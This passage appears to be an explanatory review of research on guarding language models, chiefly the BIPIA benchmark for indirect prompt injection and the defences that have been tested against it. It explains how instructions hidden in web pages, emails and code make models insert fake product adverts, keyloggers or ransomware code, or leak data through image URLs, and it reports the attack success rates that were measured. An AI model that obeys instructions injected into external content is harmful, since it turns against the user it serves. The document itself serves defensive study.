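| SciGuard with Mixtral | 4.91 | 3.43 | 70.00% | 72.86% |

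GPT-4 and Gemini nearly reached the maximum Redteam score without SciGuard, so they had little room to improve. The Jailbreak scores are more informative. SciGuard raised them for all three models, but Mixtral with SciGuard still scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Like the self-reminder, SciGuard depends heavily on the model that applies the rules.

With GPT-4, SciGuard gave 11 more correct answers out of 70 on Legislation, a less surprising gain because SciGuard can look up the law. ChemCrow, an earlier chemistry agent that also runs on GPT-4, is a more demanding comparison. It scored 4.92 on Redteam and 4.88 on Jailbreak, so much of the improvement over plain GPT-4 may come from using an agent with tools, and less from SciGuard's particular design.

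Yi and his colleagues acknowledge that SciGuard relies partly on what users say about themselves and their aims, and users can lie. It may also block safe substances or miss dangerous ones. SciMT does not cover every risk in chemistry. Because the same team built the benchmark and the system, an independent test would be more informative than another high score on SciMT. The models in the table are several generations old.

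The earlier version on Yi's homepage, *Control Risk for Potential Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in Science*, does not list Haoxiang Guan, now a joint first author.

Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science*, present SciGuard as an example of the specialised protection that scientific uses of AI need. Later tests suggest that such protection is still needed. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, reports a difference of 87 percentage points between the attack success rates of the most and least secure models.

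Yi and colleagues showed that someone who has an open-access model's weights can undo its alignment. SciGuard and the self-reminder therefore cannot protect the model from that person.

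## Indirect prompt injection: the BIPIA benchmark and its defences

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when a user asks about that text. The user is the victim, whereas self-reminders and SciGuard protect against malicious users. Yi and colleagues built BIPIA to measure how often these attacks succeed and to test ways to prevent them. They posted the paper in December 2023, revised it in January 2025 and published it at KDD 2025.

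### How the attack works

In the paper's main example, a user asks GPT-4 to summarise the news on a web page. The article is about a rugby player with a torn chest muscle, but its last line is an instruction to promote a fake antivirus product called AntiV. GPT-4 summarises the injury correctly, then advises readers to protect their devices with AntiV, now on sale. Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that the advice came from an attacker.

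Indirect prompt injection is possible because applications combine the user's request with external content (the third-party text that the request is about) and send both to the model as one piece of text. Both parts are in ordinary language, and nothing forces the model to treat the external content as material for the task rather than as instructions.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues first described this kind of attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), ten months before BIPIA. They demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools, and found that text invisible to a human reader could control Bing's assistant. They also warned that instructions injected into an email could make an email assistant send the same instructions to other people, spreading the attack like a computer worm.

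These demonstrations proved that the attack was practical, but they could not show how often it would succeed or which models were most at risk. Measuring this requires a large, standard set of attacks, which BIPIA supplied. The first version of the paper mentions concurrent work that built a similar test from basic language tasks.

### What BIPIA contains

BIPIA covers five tasks: answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and summarising text. It has 30 types of attack for the four text tasks and 20 for the code task, with five instructions of each type. Half of the types are reserved for training defences, so a model fine-tuned on BIPIA is tested on types of attack it has not seen.

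Some of the text attacks distract the model with an unrelated task. Others make its answer hard to read, for instance by having it write backwards or in a cipher. The rest have a specific aim such as advertising, fraud or propaganda. The code attacks are injected instructions to include malicious code in the answer, such as code that records the user's keystrokes or encrypts files for ransom.

Each instruction appears at the start, in the middle and at the end of the external content. The test set has 50 emails and 75 text instructions (15 types with five instructions each), so the number of email prompts is

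50 × 75 × 3 = 11,250.

The other text tasks have 100 examples each, which gives 22,500 prompts per task. The code task has 50 examples, 50 instructions and 7,500 prompts. All the tasks together have 86,250 prompts.

The overall ASR is an average over all these prompts, so the larger tasks count for more. For GPT-4, it works out as follows:

| Task | Prompts | ASR | Successful attacks (approximate) |
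|---|---|---|---|
| Email questions | 11,250 | 15.24% | 1,715 |
| Web questions | 22,500 | 27.92% | 6,282 |
| Table questions | 22,500 | 34.72% | 7,812 |
| Summarisation | 22,500 | 39.17% | 8,813 |
| Code questions | 7,500 | 28.63% | 2,147 |
| All tasks | 86,250 | 31.0% | 26,769 |

A simple average of the five rates would be 29.1%, close to the overall figure, but the rates vary considerably between tasks. The overall figure is about twice GPT-4's rate on emails, so the email result would be more useful to a company building an email assistant.

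### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Yi and colleagues tested 25 models and found that all were vulnerable. More capable models tended to have higher attack success rates. The correlation between capability and attack success rate was 0.64 overall and 0.66 on the text tasks, but there was no correlation on the code task.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fit the pattern, with overall ASRs of 31.0% and 26.2%, compared with 15.3% for Vicuna-13B and 12.4% for Vicuna-7B. WizardLM-70B is an exception, with an ASR of only 8.0% despite having more than five times as many parameters as Vicuna-13B. Such exceptions are unsurprising because a correlation of 0.64 leaves more than half of the variation between models unexplained.

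The way BIPIA counts success may also produce some of the correlation. Certain attacks count as successful only if the model encodes its answer, writes it in a cipher or translates it into a rare language. A weak model may attempt this and fail, which lowers its ASR even though it is no better at recognising attacks. The finding is therefore good evidence that greater capability did not protect the models of 2023, but weaker evidence that capability itself makes a model less safe.

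### Two suspected causes

The first version of the paper attributed the attacks' success mainly to models' inability to tell the user's instructions from external content. The published version adds a second cause: models do not know they should ignore instructions in external content, so a model could recognise that a sentence came from a web page and still obey it.

The defences address both problems. For the second, Yi and colleagues add an explicit reminder that tells the model not to carry out commands in the external content. This resembles the self-reminder against jailbreaks, but it concerns a third party's text rather than the user's request.

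To make the boundary clearer, they propose two main black-box defences:

- Multi-turn dialogue puts the external content in an earlier turn of the conversation and the user's request in the current one. Models tend to respond most strongly to the latest turn, so an instruction further back should have less influence.
- In-context learning puts worked examples at the start of the prompt. Each example contains an injected instruction and an answer that ignores it.

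Yi and colleagues also developed a white-box defence, which changes the model's parameters and so needs access to them. It adds two tokens to the model's vocabulary to mark where external content begins and ends. They then fine-tuned the model on prompts that contain attacks, paired with answers that ignore the attacks. For the rugby article, a suitable answer would describe the injury and leave out AntiV.

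The training answers can come from BIPIA's reference answers, the original model or GPT-4. The two models generate their answers from prompts without the injected instructions, so those instructions cannot affect the answers.

Yi and colleagues removed the reminder and the boundary measures in turn to see which mattered more. Removing either from the black-box defences raised the ASR, and removing the boundary measures raised it more. The same was true of the white-box defence, perhaps because fine-tuning already trains the model to behave as the reminder instructs.

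### What the defences achieved

The black-box defences helped in most cases but left many attacks working:

| Model | ASR without defence | With in-context examples | With multi-turn dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31.0% | 24.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.2% | 18.8% | 18.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 15.3% | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.4% | 8.9% | 6.2% |

Multi-turn dialogue worked better than in-context examples for every model, and it did little harm to ordinary performance. The authors measured ordinary performance by the share of words in a reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer. For GPT-4, this share rose slightly from 0.70 to 0.72 with multi-turn dialogue and fell to 0.66 with in-context examples.

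The benefit varied between tasks. Multi-turn dialogue cut GPT-4's ASR from 28.6% to 1.0% on code questions, but only from 27.9% to 25.9% on web questions. Yi and colleagues suggest that strong models follow the boundary more easily when the external content is short, as it is in the email and code tasks.

In-context examples made Vicuna-13B more vulnerable overall. Its attack success rate on emails almost doubled, from 12.4% to 23.5%, while its rate on code fell from 17.6% to 4.7%. This contradicts the paper's statement that all the black-box defences substantially reduced the attack success rate. A developer would have to test the examples on the model and task in question before relying on them.

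Fine-tuning worked much better against BIPIA's attacks, but it sometimes damaged the model's general ability. Yi and colleagues measured that ability with MT-Bench, which scores answers to open-ended questions out of 10.

| Model | Source of training answers | ASR | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | No fine-tuning | 12.4% | 4.81 |
| Vicuna-7B | BIPIA's reference answers | 2.1% | 4.29 |
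| Vicuna-7B | Original model | 2.4% | 4.57 |
| Vicuna-7B | GPT-4 | 0.5% | 4.83 |
| Vicuna-13B | No fine-tuning | 15.3% | 5.21 |
| Vicuna-13B | BIPIA's reference answers | 1.9% | 1.66 |
| Vicuna-13B | Original model | 0.5% | 4.34 |
| Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 | 0.5% | 4.55 |

GPT-4's answers gave the best results. With them, Vicuna-7B's MT-Bench score did not fall, but Vicuna-13B's fell by about 13%. The paper's claim of near-complete protection without compromising performance therefore holds only for the smaller model. BIPIA's reference answers were a poor choice for Vicuna-13B, probably because the model learned to answer everything in their rigid style, with little explanation.

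The overall ASR can also hide a failure on one task. When Vicuna-7B was trained on its own earlier answers, its ASR on code questions rose from 16.3% to 22.4%, even though its ASR on every text task fell below 1%.

Yi and colleagues could not test fine-tuning, the strongest defence in the paper, on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 because OpenAI does not release their parameters. They tested it only on two small open models, which were less vulnerable to begin with. Yi and colleagues describe OpenAI's later "instruction hierarchy", which trains models to prioritise instructions from some sources over others, as an extension of the same approach to a wider range of attacks.

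### Why fixed attacks are not enough

BIPIA tests every model and defence against the same attack instructions. This makes comparisons fair, but real attackers can reword an instruction that fails and try again, as they can with jailbreaks. A defence that stops every attack in a benchmark may therefore still fail against a reworded one.

Yi and colleagues assume that attackers know which model an application uses and, if the model is open, have its parameters. The benchmark's attack instructions do not use this knowledge, so its attack success rates are better read as those of an attacker who makes no effort to get round the defence.

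Even with an ASR of 0.5%, the fine-tuned Vicuna-13B followed the injected instruction in about 400 of the 86,250 prompts. An attacker needs only one injection that works, and can then use it on many people. Later research has repeatedly found that defences that work well against fixed attacks do much worse against attackers who adapt.

The authors warn developers not to rely too heavily on their defences without carefully testing and red-teaming the complete application. They also removed attacks that could harm people's health or property. This was a responsible choice for a public dataset, but it leaves some of the most serious cases untested.

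### Detecting injected instructions

Wen and colleagues, including Yueqi Xie and Wu, built a detector that checks external content before the model uses it and discards anything that appears to contain an instruction.

The detector relies on the idea that an instruction changes the internal state of a model that processes it. It gives the document to Llama 3.1, an open model, and records the values computed in one of its middle layers. It also calculates how that layer's parameters would have to change to make the model reply "Sure", as it might when agreeing to a request. A small classifier uses both sets of numbers to determine whether the document contains an instruction.

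The classifier needed only 200 training examples. In the hardest test, which hid BIPIA's instructions in news articles, it was right 96.90% of the time. A model asked directly whether a text contained hidden instructions was right 44.65% of the time, worse than guessing. The classifier performed much worse with a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions, which supports the idea behind it.

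On the BIPIA benchmark, the detector cut the attack success rate from 33.57% to 0.12% for GPT-3.5 and from 24.06% to 0.03% for Vicuna-7B. Wen and colleagues report the 0.03% figure in the abstract of the published version. Vicuna-7B's starting rate is about twice the 12.4% that the published BIPIA paper reports on the same benchmark.

An accuracy of 96.90% may still be too low for everyday use. Half the test documents were poisoned, whereas most documents in real use are clean. If one document in 1,000 were poisoned and the detector made errors equally often on both kinds, it would discard about 30 clean documents for every poisoned one it caught. The clean texts in the test were encyclopaedia and news articles, which seldom contain instructions. Emails and manuals often do, and might cause more false alarms.

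Wen and colleagues acknowledge that discarding a whole document can lose useful information, and hope to remove only the injected part in future. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, tested two ways of doing this. One divides the document into segments and drops the suspicious ones, and the other trains a model to find and cut out the injected instruction. Researchers have also continued to study models' internal states, for example in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026).

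### Microsoft's layers of defence

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, published in July 2025, describes how the company protects its own products. Microsoft assumes that some injections will get through and tries to limit the harm they can do.

The first layer makes injections less likely to work. Microsoft writes system prompts that warn the model about external content, and uses a technique called Spotlighting to distinguish that content from the user's request. Spotlighting can put markers around the text, insert a special character between words or encode the whole text. The first version of the BIPIA paper had already proposed the first two methods. Keegan Hines of Microsoft co-wrote the BIPIA paper and is first author of the 2024 paper on Spotlighting.

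A classifier called Prompt Shields then looks for known kinds of injection. Like the defences in the BIPIA paper, these measures only lower the probability of a successful attack.

Other measures can prevent a particular kind of harm, whatever the model does. For example, an injected instruction might make an assistant display an image whose web address contains the user's private data. When the browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft responded to a report of this attack by blocking the route the data took. It also restricts which files an assistant can read, and requires the user's approval for some actions, such as sending an email that Copilot drafted.

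In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) illustrates the risk to such products with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the user doing anything. BIPIA evaluates only the text a model produces, so it could not show whether a defence such as blocking images would have prevented the leak.

Microsoft has also run a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 people tried to defeat its defences. It released over 370,000 of their prompts for other researchers. Contestants could revise attacks that failed, so the contest complements a fixed benchmark like BIPIA.

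### Results for 2026 models

AI companies now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, was more resistant to indirect injection than its predecessor.

Indirect attacks remain harder to stop than direct ones, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user. According to Cross, OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% for resisting direct injection and 97.13% for resisting indirect injection in October 2026. If these scores are the shares of attacks that failed, about one direct attack in 10,000 and one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for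 the previous generation.

Success rates also depend on what the model is doing and, as with jailbreaks, on how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed on all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

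These results are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 31.0% on BIPIA, but they suggest that more capable models are no longer necessarily more vulnerable. The newest models are far more capable than GPT-4, yet their developers have made them harder to attack.

Determined attackers can still find weaknesses. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security vendor and benefits when such risks look serious, but *FrontierBreach*, unlike BIPIA, tests whether an injection can lead an agent to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with a system.
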